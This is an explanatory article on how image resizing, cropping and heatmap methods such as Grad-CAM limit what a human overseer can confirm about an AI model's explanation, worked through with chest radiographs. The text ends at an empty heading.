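# Checking AI explanations when the model and its human overseer see different inputs

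## How do a model and its overseer come to see different inputs?

Human oversight of an AI system often consists of reading an explanation. The system labels an X-ray or describes a photograph, then adds an explanation of how it reached that output, such as a coloured map laid over the image or a few sentences about what the image contains. A person, the overseer, then accepts, rejects or corrects the output.

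The overseer and the model often have different inputs, although this check assumes they have the same one. The model input is the exact data that enter the model after preprocessing, in which software resizes, crops and adjusts the contrast of the original. The overseer's view is the image, text or signal that the person gets. Any difference between the two is an input mismatch. People and models can also detect or use different things in identical data, which is a perceptual mismatch.

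A chest radiograph makes a good worked example. It has a known physical size, so one can say in millimetres what each step removes.

### From the detector to the model

The film begins as a grid of numbers. *Impact of computers in radiography*, an article on digital X-ray equipment, lists 35 by 43 cm among the most common detector sizes and 0.143 mm as one manufacturer's pixel size. At 0.14 mm per pixel, a film that size has about 2,500 by 3,070 pixels. One real detector, described in a device summary that Innolitics (2020) republishes, has a grid of 2,500 by 3,052. The images in MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection of 377,110 chest films, average 2,500 by 3,056 pixels, according to *ISLE* (2023), a paper on software for running AI on hospital images.

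Each pixel holds a grey value, commonly one of 4,096 (12 bits). That is more than anyone can tell apart. Under the best conditions the eye distinguishes 700 to 900 shades, as Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023), in *WindowNet*, point out, and so radiologists use contrast windowing. They pick a band of grey values and stretch it across the screen's whole range from black to white. Two numbers define the band, its centre or level (WL) and its width (WW). For a pixel value p,

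window(p) = min(max(p, L), U), where L = WL − WW/2 and U = WL + WW/2.

A window with a level of 2,500 and a width of 3,000 keeps the greys from 1,000 to 4,000 and turns everything darker black and everything lighter white. On a screen with 256 greys, each screen grey covers 16 original values when the full range is shown, but only about four when the window is 1,000 wide. Radiologists change the window as they read, so the overseer sees a series of pictures.

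The model usually gets one fixed rendering of an image. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes scaling the hospital files to 256 greys, applying histogram equalisation (which spreads the greys so that each occurs about equally often) and saving the result as compressed JPEGs. *CheXpert Plus* (2024) includes the code for a similar conversion of another large collection. That code rescales before it equalises, so neighbouring greys are merged before the contrast is stretched, and no later step can separate them.

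To measure the effect of the missing greys, Wollek and colleagues trained the same classifier on 8-bit and 12-bit versions of the MIMIC films. They compared AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates films with a finding from films without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The mean rose from 0.759 with 8-bit films to 0.772 with 12-bit films. Detection of fractures improved most, from 0.664 to 0.710, while results for two of the fourteen labels got slightly worse. All the films came from a single institution, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

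Resizing removes far more information. *Assessing the Impact of Image Resolution on Deep Learning* reports that most studies that train models to outline structures in chest films shrink the images to 224 by 224 pixels because of limits on graphics hardware, and warns that subtle signs of disease may be lost. At that size, each pixel in the model's input covers about 1.6 by 1.9 mm of film and replaces about 150 original pixels.

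Shrinking an image for the model can fade or erase anything thinner than a millimetre. For example, a vertical line might be two pixels wide (0.28 mm) and differ from its surroundings by 20 grey levels out of 256. Each model pixel spans about eleven original pixels from left to right, so averaging reduces the difference to 20 × 2/11, or under four grey levels. Software that samples single pixels instead of averaging may miss the line altogether.

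The square format also distorts the film, because 43 cm of height and 35 cm of width take up the same number of pixels. Cropping avoids the distortion but removes part of the image. If the software shrinks the film until the width fits and then trims the height, it removes 8 cm of film. A central crop takes 4 cm from each end, which can include the tips of the lungs.

On average, chest X-ray classifiers perform only slightly worse on smaller images. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, trained classifiers on seven collections with 816,183 films in total. Going from 224 to 512 pixels a side raised AUROC in adults by a median of about one percentage point. The gains were largest for small spots and for findings that depend on a boundary, whereas enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs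 changed little. Going to 1,024 pixels helped significantly in only two of fifteen comparisons. Some models got much worse at that size, though, so the lack of further improvement may be partly due to how the team built and trained them.

Other results show the same pattern. A table in *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025), reproduced from earlier work, shows the AUROC for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which may show only as a fine line) rising from 0.856 at 256 pixels to 0.887 at 2,048, while the AUROC for an enlarged heart fell slightly, from 0.816 to 0.799. *Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection* (Buyukdemirci and Saritas, 2026) reports on 18 detectors trained on mammograms at six input sizes. From the smallest input size to the largest, the median detection score rose from 0.367 to 0.441 for the smallest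 third of masses, but by only 0.007 for medium-sized masses. So the input mismatch matters a good deal for a faint edge or a tiny mass, but little for an enlarged heart.

Many current models then divide the image into patches. A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches cuts a 224-pixel image into a grid of 14 by 14 squares, each covering about 25 by 31 mm of the film, and converts each square into a list of numbers called a token. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, passes such tokens to its language model.

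This step can change an answer even when a person would notice nothing wrong. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) placed unaltered pictures on larger white canvases, so an overseer would see the same picture with a margin. They tested five model families on 1,000 image-question pairs. Adding white in both directions lowered accuracy by up to about 10%, which they trace mainly to models shrinking the enlarged canvas. Adding it in only one direction lowered accuracy by 5 to 18%, apparently because the models handle unusually long or tall images poorly.

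### How much the leading models take in

Vision-language models accept much larger images than the 224-pixel classifiers, but the limits differ between developers and between settings. Anthropic's developer guide *Vision* gives limits of 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 patches of 28 by 28 pixels for Claude 4.7 and later models. For its other models, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 patches. Larger images are shrunk by the exact rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches and lets the developer choose a level of detail. The "high" level allows 2,500 patches, "low" fits the image into 512 by 512 pixels, and the default leaves a chest film at full size. These rules give the following sizes for the 35 by 43 cm film.

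| Model input | Film after resizing, in pixels | Film covered by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Detector original | 2,500 × 3,070 | 0.14 mm |
| Classifier at 224 pixels | 224 × 224 | 1.6 × 1.9 mm |
| Classifier at 512 pixels | 512 × 512 | 0.7 × 0.8 mm |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,736 × 2,132 | 0.20 mm |
| Other Claude models | 980 × 1,204 | 0.36 mm |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 1,430 × 1,760 | 0.24 mm |
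| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | about 417 × 512 | 0.84 mm |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 2,500 × 3,070 | 0.14 mm |

Google's *Media resolution* gives the limit for Gemini 4 and Gemini 3 models in tokens, about 1,120 per image by default and 2,240 at most. Converting that limit into millimetres also requires knowing how many pixels each token covers.

The film is used here only to show scale, since both Anthropic and OpenAI advise against relying on their general models for specialised scans such as CT. The table shows that the size of the mismatch can depend on a single setting. With the same film and the same model, GPT-6 Astra, a pixel can be 0.14 mm wide or six times that, and an overseer who reads only the answer cannot tell which. With Claude, images are shrunk without warning unless the developer asks for an error message instead.

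These services take ordinary image formats such as JPEG and PNG, so someone must first convert the hospital's file and choose one rendering of its greys, which loses information. Claude and OpenAI's models also don't receive the file's metadata, which in a hospital file normally includes the physical scale. If a written answer mentions a 6 mm nodule, the 6 mm must come from the prompt, from markings in the picture or from a guess based on the anatomy.

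### What the overseer gets to read

The best-known way to explain a model's output on an image is the heatmap, or saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that some method scores as important to the output. Software typically computes the heatmap on the model's coarse grid and stretches it over the full-size film. The overseer then sees a patch of colour over fine anatomy, some of which was missing from the model's input.

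A vision-language model can give a written account instead, for example that a nodule in the right upper lung has an irregular edge. It produces this account the same way it produces its answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the resized image still showed the edge. Such models can write accounts like this even without an image. The overseer looks at the original film, finds an irregular edge and takes the account as confirmed.

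Some systems show earlier cases that the model scores as similar to the present one, along with their diagnoses. The mismatch can then affect both the present case and the earlier ones. If the model compared shrunken copies while the overseer compares the originals, the overseer may find the cases alike or unlike because of details that played no part in the model's comparison.

### Four ways in which the inputs can differ

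The model may receive less information than the person. For example, a radiologist may see a fine line on a film that is completely lost in the 224-pixel version given to the model. The overseer may then assume the model used evidence it never had.

The model may also receive input that its overseer doesn't. Researchers have controlled voice assistants with ultrasound, which microphones pick up but people can't hear. If an assistant accurately reported that it had received such a command, a person in the room who had heard nothing would conclude that it was malfunctioning.

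In other systems, the model and the overseer each see something the other doesn't. WindowNet, a classifier built by Wollek and colleagues, receives all 12 bits of greyscale and learns fourteen contrast windows, which it applies side by side. A radiologist has to look through one window at a time, but sees far more spatial detail because WindowNet works on images of 224 by 224 pixels. WindowNet's mean AUROC was 0.812, against 0.759 for the ordinary 8-bit model. A version with the extra layers but without the windowing reached 0.790, so the windows account for less than half of the gain.

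Finally, the model and its overseer may get the same data but use different features of it. A well-known example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow on the ground. The dog's face was also in the image, so a sharper image would not have helped. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, found that models also differ in how they use the background. People recognise objects more easily in a fitting scene. LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model, named the object correctly in 62% of full scenes and in 71% when plain grey replaced the background. InternVL3.5 behaved more as people do, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 76% without the scene. Perceptual mismatch therefore varies between models, so an overseer can't assume that what they learn about one model applies to another.

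### The hope of a common view

The husky and the ultrasound both appear in an early statement of the whole problem, *People and AI See Things Differently* (Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman, 2019), a Microsoft Research position paper for a workshop on human-centred machine learning. *People and AI See Things Differently* argues that human checks on AI often fail because people and machines perceive and reason about the world differently, and people form a wrong mental model of the system. For example, passengers in a partly self-driving car may assume that it registers everything they can see, when many such cars at the time concentrated on moving objects and ignored stationary ones. The paper links this mismatch to serious crashes and suggests that drivers who knew about it could have taken back control in time.

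The husky classifier has been grouped with cases where people perceive something that computers do not. This blurs a distinction that matters for oversight, because a missing input and an unused input need different remedies. Better resolution can restore a line missing from the model's input, but it won't help a model that has learned to rely on the snow.

Amershi and colleagues also see an advantage in the difference. If people and machines err in different places, the two together could do better than either alone. They cite a 2016 simulation on diagnosing breast cancer metastases in which combining the two cut human error by up to 85%, assuming the pair could always tell whose verdict to follow. An overseer needs that same skill, and Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation doesn't show how to acquire it.

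To remedy this, they propose two design principles: interaction between people and AI should build on their shared perceptual abilities, and where different perceptions lead to different conclusions, the system should make it easy for a person to verify the output. They add that verification needs enough evidence, enough time, and a level of trust that is neither too high nor too low. Verification becomes harder when retraining changes the model's behaviour, or when nobody can observe the correct answer.

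Their main example comes from pathology. They write that a system can lay a heatmap over the image of a slide, whatever perceptual ability it uses to find a tumour, "allowing the human to inspect the slide to validate the AI's findings". Similarly, a car with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could show the driver a view they understand, with the objects it has detected highlighted.

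This strong expectation implies that a person can validate a finding without access to what the model perceived, as long as the system translates its evidence into a picture the person can read. The paper offers no experiment to support it. The expectation holds only if the heatmap marks what the model used and the slide shows enough at that spot for a person to check the finding by eye. Experiments with clinicians, with vision-language models and with people who cannot perceive the input at all now test this expectation.

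## Which claims could an inspection confirm in principle?

An overseer who accepts an explanation usually accepts several claims at once, and they need different kinds of evidence. Suppose a classifier receives a chest film at 224 by 224 pixels and reports a nodule, a small rounded spot, in the right upper lung. A heatmap marks that part of the lung. A written account adds that the result depended on the nodule's irregular edge, and that the hospital's marker in the corner of the film played no part. A radiologist with the full-size film now has five claims to judge:

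- The correctness claim is that the film really shows a nodule there, and not, for example, a blood vessel seen end-on.
- The location claim is that the output depended on the right upper lung.
- The feature claim is that the output depended on the nodule's irregular edge.
- The absence claim is that the output did not depend on the hospital's marker.
- The availability claim is that the irregular edge was still present in the 224-pixel image.

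The correctness claim is about the patient. The location, feature and absence claims are about the model, because each implies something about how the output would change if part of the input changed. The availability claim is about the preprocessing, and a person can test it without running the model.

Inspecting the input cannot confirm some claims that a model's output is correct. A radiologist can see a nodule on a film, but checking a classifier's report of cancer would usually take a biopsy.

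### A definition of confirmation

Formal accounts of oversight tend to assume that the person and the machine see the same input. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems in which people and machines decide together, defines an oversight policy as a function. It takes the machine's input, its output and the person's own expertise, and returns "accept" or "reject". This assumes that the person has everything the machine had, so when their inputs differ, the definition has to treat the two inputs separately.

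Let X be the scene, here the patient's chest as the detector recorded it. Preprocessing turns X into the model input m(X), while the overseer sees h(X). The model f returns the output f(m(X)), accompanied by an explanation e. The overseer usually doesn't know how f works and may not know m either, so a "situation" consists of a scene, a model and a preprocessing rule.

Inspection confirms a claim if the claim holds in every situation that would show the overseer the same view, output and explanation. It refutes the claim if the claim fails in all of those situations. If the claim holds in some and fails in others, inspection can't determine whether it is true.

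"Every situation" means every situation that the overseer can't already rule out, for example from knowledge of anatomy or of the resizing rule. This standard is strict, and in practice people may accept a claim that holds in nearly all the likely situations. But the strict standard identifies the claims that even the most careful inspection cannot settle.

### What the model cannot have used

Suppose two films differ only in the edge of the nodule, which is irregular in X₁ and smooth in X₂, and resizing makes them identical, so that m(X₁) = m(X₂). Then f(m(X₁)) = f(m(X₂)) for every model f. (If the model's output is partly random, the output probabilities are the same.) Resizing can easily remove such a difference when the software averages pixels. A block with half its pixels at grey level 100 and half at 140 averages to 120, and so does a block of uniform 120.

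The output therefore can't have depended on the edge, so the radiologist can reject the written account without knowing anything about the network. The feature claim is false, but the nodule may still be there.

By the same argument, a person can confirm some claims that the model did not use a particular feature. If the software cropped out the corner with the hospital's marker, the model did not use the marker. It may still have identified the hospital, because scanners leave other traces in an image. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a hip-fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner.

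The argument holds only if the overseer knows the preprocessing, since the full-size film doesn't show what preprocessing removed, and if the two model inputs are exactly equal. A fine line that fades to under four grey levels is still present, and a model may detect it in a small image where a person sees nothing. So a radiologist who sees the edge in the resized image can confirm the availability claim, but one who doesn't see it can't refute the claim without comparing pixel values.

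Finding the edge in the model input doesn't show that the model used it. A person can therefore sometimes refute the feature claim by inspecting the input, but can never confirm it that way.

### One heatmap, two explanations

Suppose one classifier responds to the nodule's brightness and another to its irregular edge. A program makes a heatmap for each by covering one square of the image at a time and recording how far the classifier's score falls. Covering the nodule hides both its brightness and its edge. If both classifiers give a score of 0.9 with the nodule visible and 0.1 with it covered, both heatmaps show a fall of 0.8 in that square. The radiologist sees the same film, output and heatmap for both classifiers, but the feature claim is true of only one.

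This heatmap supports the location claim, but only because the program changed the input and measured the result. The overseer is reading the outcome of an intervention test, which many widely used methods don't perform.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are "complete" and "linear", including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores for all the features add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on a baseline, such as an all-black image. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

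For a model f with a single feature z and a baseline of 0, completeness fixes the feature's score at f(z) − f(0). At z = 1, this score is zero for both f(z) = 0 and f(z) = z² − z. The first function ignores z, but the second has a slope of 1 at that point, so its output responds to small changes in z. A score of zero therefore doesn't show whether the model is sensitive to the feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks. For any feature score and any model behaviour near the image, some model in the class has both. Someone relying on the score alone therefore has no guarantee of doing better than chance at telling whether the model is sensitive to, say, a watermark on an X-ray.

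The theorem covers the worst case, and trained networks might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the scores with what happened when they varied a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. Simpler methods, such as taking the gradient, sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image tests scored single pixels, however, while a radiologist reads whole patches of colour, so these results are stronger evidence against feature claims than against location claims. As a remedy, the team proposes running the model many times with the feature changed.

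*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are correlated. For example, if large nodules tend to have irregular edges, one classifier could rely mainly on size and an equally accurate one mainly on the edge. A ranking that is faithful to each classifier must differ between them, unless it leaves size and edge unranked. An overseer may therefore read a different explanation for the same film after the model is retrained, even though its accuracy has not changed.

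### Why absence claims are harder

The claim "The model did not use the marker" is about one property, so an inspector can test it by covering the marker. "The model used no shortcut" is harder to confirm because it is about every property that could serve as a shortcut. A single counterexample refutes it, but people only look for the shortcuts they think of.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this with planted shortcuts. They trained classifiers on hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs after adding a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. When an image contained the tag, heatmaps usually marked it, but they often did so even for models that didn't rely on it. They compared heatmaps of hand radiographs with an ideal map that showed only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The simplest method scored 0.65 for a model that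 relied on the tag and 0.56 for one that didn't. All the heatmap methods did poorly on the blurred background.

The team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Among those who had not heard about possible shortcuts, no type of explanation led people to clearly reject the faulty models. Those who had heard about them clearly rejected the faulty models only when given explanations from a method that scores how much the model relies on a concept the user names in advance.

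*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts if one compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut. That comparison is useful for ranking methods in a laboratory, but an overseer with only one model has no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

### Who has the better information?

*Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) defines one source of information as dominating another if and only if every decision maker prefers it. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that this is the case exactly when one could produce the weaker source from the stronger by discarding detail or adding noise. The weaker source is then called a "garbling" of the stronger.

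*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook, compares one noisy signal with two independent ones. The same comparison can be made with radiologists. Suppose each is right three times in four about whether a film shows a nodule, and half of all films show one. One opinion is a garbling of two, since anyone with two can ignore the second, so two opinions dominate one, which means they are never worse and for some decisions are better. They don't raise the share of correct guesses, which stays at 75%, because the second opinion either agrees with the first or produces a tie. But they do help a doctor who orders a CT scan only when the probability of a nodule exceeds 80%. One opinion can raise that probability only to 75%, while two that agree there is a nodule raise it to 90%.

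Blackwell's order can compare the model's and overseer's sources in three of the four cases of mismatch. When the model gets a shrunken copy of the overseer's film, its input is a garbling of the overseer's view, so the overseer has the better source for every decision. When the model gets everything the overseer does and more, the model has the better source. When both get the same data, the sources are equal. The order can't rank the input of WindowNet, the classifier with all the greys but little spatial detail, against the radiologist's sharp view through one contrast window, because neither is a garbling of the other. Blackwell's order also assumes that decision makers use all the information in a source, so it can't show whether a model relies on the husky or the snow.

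An overseer with a better source than the model's can use it to check the model's answer, but needs more than that to check its reasoning. *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals* (2024) explains that someone who observes the dominant source may not know what the other source showed. Suppose a radiologist has a sharp CT scan and the model had an X-ray of the same patient. The radiologist may be better able to judge a nodule, but can't tell from the scan whether the nodule's edge was visible on the X-ray. To check a claim about what information was available to the model, the overseer needs the model's input or a way to reconstruct it.

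### Do explanations help only when they prove the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI system reports only that the maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check, but if the system also draws the path, the person only has to follow it. Many hard problems in computer science also have solutions that take a very long time to find but are quick to check.

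Even a poor system can be useful if a person can tell when its answers are right. Fok and Weld imagine a system that is right 10% of the time and a person who, working alone, is right 80% of the time. If the person can always tell when the system is right, they accept those answers and solve the rest themselves, which raises their accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Most explanations of AI outputs don't let a person verify the answer the way a path drawn through a maze does. A radiologist shown a heatmap, for example, still has to decide whether the marked spot is a nodule. Heatmaps can expose a serious flaw, such as a lung cancer classifier's dependence on an artefact outside the lung, but Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. First, a model can be wrong for reasons that look sensible, so the person notices no problem. Second, it can be right for a bad reason, in which case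 the person may reject a correct answer and at best has to start again from scratch.

As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well with just the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published. The five successes were also on mazes and question-answering tasks, which are very different from radiology.

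Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, object that an explanation can help without proving anything. In their framework, a function computes the explanation from the AI's input and output, so an ideal reasoner who already has both gains nothing from it. People do gain, because they miss things in what they see. A heatmap might get a radiologist to look again at a corner of the lung and find a nodule there, even though the heatmap is not evidence of one.

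Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heatmaps that highlighted words raised accuracy by ten percentage points, although such highlights don't prove that a review is fake. Randomly placed highlights raised it by seven, so most of the benefit may have had little to do with what the model used. Fok and Weld list fake-review studies of this kind as failures, because the person and the AI together did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. The two sides disagree partly because they measure success differently. The objection succeeds if the aim is for people to do better than they would without an explanation, but the case for verification is still better supported if the aim is to catch a strong model's mistakes.

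The objection also depends on what the overseer can see. Guo and colleagues show that even the model's answer adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has the model's whole input. An overseer who lacks part of that input can learn something new from both the answer and the explanation, so explanations can add the most where people are least able to check them.

More detail doesn't necessarily help. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), five AI verifiers judged answers about medical images. Some received a true but irrelevant coordinate, and others received the coordinate that settled the question. Only the relevant coordinate made the verifiers better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures whether a written justification helps someone judge if an answer is correct, and reports that making justifications more helpful requires outside information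 suited to the subject. An earlier film of the same patient might be enough to check a claim about the nodule, but a more fluent account would not.

### Checking the answer and checking the reasoning

Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions. For those, they consider an explanation's faithfulness, or whether it correctly reports what the output depended on, secondary. If the drawn path leads out of the maze, it doesn't matter how the system found it. They accept that auditing a model is a different task. To learn whether a classifier will still work with a new scanner, a hospital has to find out what the classifier relies on, and a thousand correct answers on the old scanner's images may not reveal that.

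A person can check the model's answer by comparing it with the patient, but checking its reasoning requires comparing the explanation with the model's behaviour on the input it actually received. A radiologist who finds the nodule still doesn't know whether the model used the nodule's edge.

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation would not show how the phenomenon it predicts works. If a classifier predicted cancer accurately and really did rely on some texture in the lung, the texture might still have no part in the disease. Establishing that it did have a part would take independent theory or experiments.

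### Predictions for the four cases

The table below applies the definition to each claim in each case. It assumes a competent overseer who has enough time, knows the preprocessing rule and has not seen the results of any intervention test. "Confirmable" also assumes that the evidence is good enough to establish the claim. A film, for example, is good enough to establish a nodule but not cancer. When the model receives more than the overseer, the entries cover answers and explanations that depend on the part the overseer lacks. When each receives something the other lacks, the entries cover answers and explanations that depend on both unshared parts, so the overseer can find a contradiction but cannot complete the check.

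Experiments could prove these predictions wrong. For example, showing radiologists the resized image should help them reject false feature claims but not recognise true ones. If a model and a person already share the same data, giving both a sharper picture should not help settle a location claim.

| Claim | Model gets less | Model gets more | Each gets something the other lacks | Same data, different features |
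|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Confirmable | Needs another test | Refutable only | Confirmable |
| Location | Refutable only, if cropping removed the area | Needs another test | Refutable only, if cropping removed the area | Needs another test |
| Feature | Refutable only | Needs another test | Refutable only | Refutable only, if the feature is plainly missing |
| Absence | Confirmable for erased details, otherwise needs another test | Needs another test | Confirmable for erased details, otherwise needs another test | Needs another test |
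| Availability | Confirmable | Needs another test | Refutable only | Confirmable |

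## What does a heatmap show once the image has been resized?

A heatmap over a chest film often begins as a grid of 49 numbers, though it can look as detailed as the film. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most popular ways to compute such a grid.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM was built for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly a learned pattern is present in each part of the image. Many networks shrink each side of a 224 by 224 pixel image by a factor of 32, so their final feature maps have 7 by 7 cells. A network can have a thousand or more of these maps.

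To explain a class such as "nodule", the software takes these steps:

1. It runs the network and records the final feature maps A¹, A², … and the class score y, which the network later converts into a probability.
2. It computes the gradient of the score for every cell, which is the rate at which the score would change if that cell's value rose slightly.
3. For each feature map k, it averages the gradients over all Z cells to get a single weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
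4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds up the results, so cell (i, j) of the heatmap gets the value Σₖ αₖAᵏᵢⱼ.
5. It sets negative values to zero, because they count against the class.
6. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, so it takes far less compute than covering one part of the image after another. But it never changes the image, so its map is not the result of an intervention test.

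Two other common methods, LIME and SHAP, do use altered images. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, hides random combinations of them and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used 1,000 combinations for each film. SHAP divides the difference between the film's score and a baseline among the parts of the film, and Chapagai and colleagues used 50 other films as the baseline.

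Both methods depend on what replaces the missing parts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that all of them rely on assumptions. It cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### The grid under the colours

On a film of 35 by 43 cm, each cell of a 7 by 7 map covers 5 by 6.1 cm, or about 31 square centimetres. A nodule 1 cm across fills less than 3% of a cell. The cell has a single value, so the map can't separate the nodule from the ribs and blood vessels around it.

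Grad-CAM software normally enlarges the heatmap with bilinear interpolation, which gives each new pixel a weighted average of the nearest cell values. This hides the cells and produces a soft patch of colour that seems to have an outline and a centre. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the hottest point falls on the centre of a cell, though in an outer cell it can extend from there to the edge of the film. A nodule in the corner of a cell is 4 cm from that centre, so the hottest colour can be 4 cm from the nodule even when the cell containing it has the highest value.

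Larger inputs and networks that shrink the image less give finer grids:

| Network and input size | Grid | Film covered by one cell | Largest distance to a cell's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that shrinks 224 pixels 32-fold | 7 × 7 | 5.0 × 6.1 cm | 4.0 cm |
| DenseNet-121, 320 pixels | 10 × 10 | 3.5 × 4.3 cm | 2.8 cm |
| VGG-16, 224 pixels | 14 × 14 | 2.5 × 3.1 cm | 2.0 cm |
| Vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, 320 pixels | 20 × 20 | 1.8 × 2.2 cm | 1.4 cm |

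Even these figures are optimistic, since a cell's value also depends on pixels outside the cell. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) points out that the region that influences a cell has no sharp border, because influence is strongest in the middle and fades outwards in a bell curve. Colour in one cell may therefore come partly from something in the next cell.

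*FeatUp* (2024) enlarges the feature maps from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 before computing the heatmap, and reports more precise heatmaps on 2,000 test photographs. For a chest film, that would shrink each heatmap cell to one pixel of the model input, but no smaller.

### How a crop moves the marks

Cropping adds a different error. Suppose the software squeezes the film into 256 by 256 pixels and passes only the central 224 by 224 to the model. This removes 16 pixels from every side. Each pixel covers 35/256 = 0.137 cm of the film's width, so the crop cuts 2.2 cm of film from the left and right. The same calculation for the height gives 2.7 cm at the top and bottom.

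The heatmap covers only the 30.6 by 37.6 cm of film left after cropping. If the viewing software stretches it over the whole film, every mark's distance from the centre grows by one seventh (a factor of 256/224). A mark that belongs 7 cm from the midline appears at 8 cm, and one at the side edge of the crop moves from 15.3 to 17.5 cm, an error of about 2 cm. The error is worse if the software keeps the film's proportions when shrinking it. The crop then covers only 30.6 cm of the film's height, and stretching the heatmap moves a mark at the crop's upper edge by 6.2 cm.

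Some of the colour then lies on parts of the film that the model never received. A radiologist who sees colour at the edge of the chest may conclude that the classifier relies on something outside the lungs, when the viewing software has put the colour in the wrong place. Anyone who knows the preprocessing rule can prevent this by placing the map only over the crop.

### Why the map is not a second opinion

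In one common type of network, which includes DenseNet-121, a heatmap over a suspicious spot is not independent evidence for the classifier's answer, even though it can seem to support it. This follows algebraically from how these networks compute the class score. They average each final feature map over its cells, then take a weighted sum of the averages and add a constant.

Let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), wₖ its weight for the class, b the constant and Z the number of cells. The score is

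y = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ.

The order of addition doesn't matter, so one can add up the feature maps within each cell first:

y − b = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ, where Mᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ.

The grid M is the class activation map, an older method that Grad-CAM generalises. In these networks the gradient is wₖ/Z in every cell, so Grad-CAM produces M scaled by a constant factor, with negative values removed. The average of M is exactly the score minus its constant term. Chapagai and colleagues therefore describe the map as a spatial rearrangement of the evidence that the score already summarises. The map shows how the score came about, but it can't confirm that the score is correct.

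The map adds information about where the evidence lies, but the version a radiologist sees doesn't show how strong the evidence is overall. Suppose a 7 by 7 map with b = −2 has one cell with the value 147 and 48 cells with 0. The average is 3 and the score is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. If the other 48 cells each have −3 instead, the average is 0.06, the score is −1.94 and the probability is 13%. The radiologist sees the same heatmap in both cases because the software sets negative values to zero.

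### Marks where the model had no input

In networks without this averaging step, a Grad-CAM map may not even show where the evidence is. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace the problem to step 3, which averages the gradients. Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with the value 3, and the score is twice the first cell's value and doesn't depend on the second. The gradients are 2 and 0, so their average is 1, and Grad-CAM gives both cells the value 3. The true contributions are 6 and 0. HiResCAM, their alternative, computes these correctly by multiplying each cell by its own gradient.

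Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau tested this on a trained network in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024). They permanently set some of the network's connections to zero so that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The network still had the right answer among its top five guesses for 87% of ordinary photographs. They then made 200 pictures, each with two animals of the same kind, one of them in the blocked area.

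Grad-CAM coloured the blocked area too. That area accounted for about 22% of the map's overall strength, compared with 49% for an evenly coloured map. Six of the other seven methods also coloured it. HiResCAM did not, but it left 61% of the image blank, including large areas that could affect the output. So colour doesn't prove that the model used an area, and a blank area may have mattered.

### Early tests of heatmaps, and later ones

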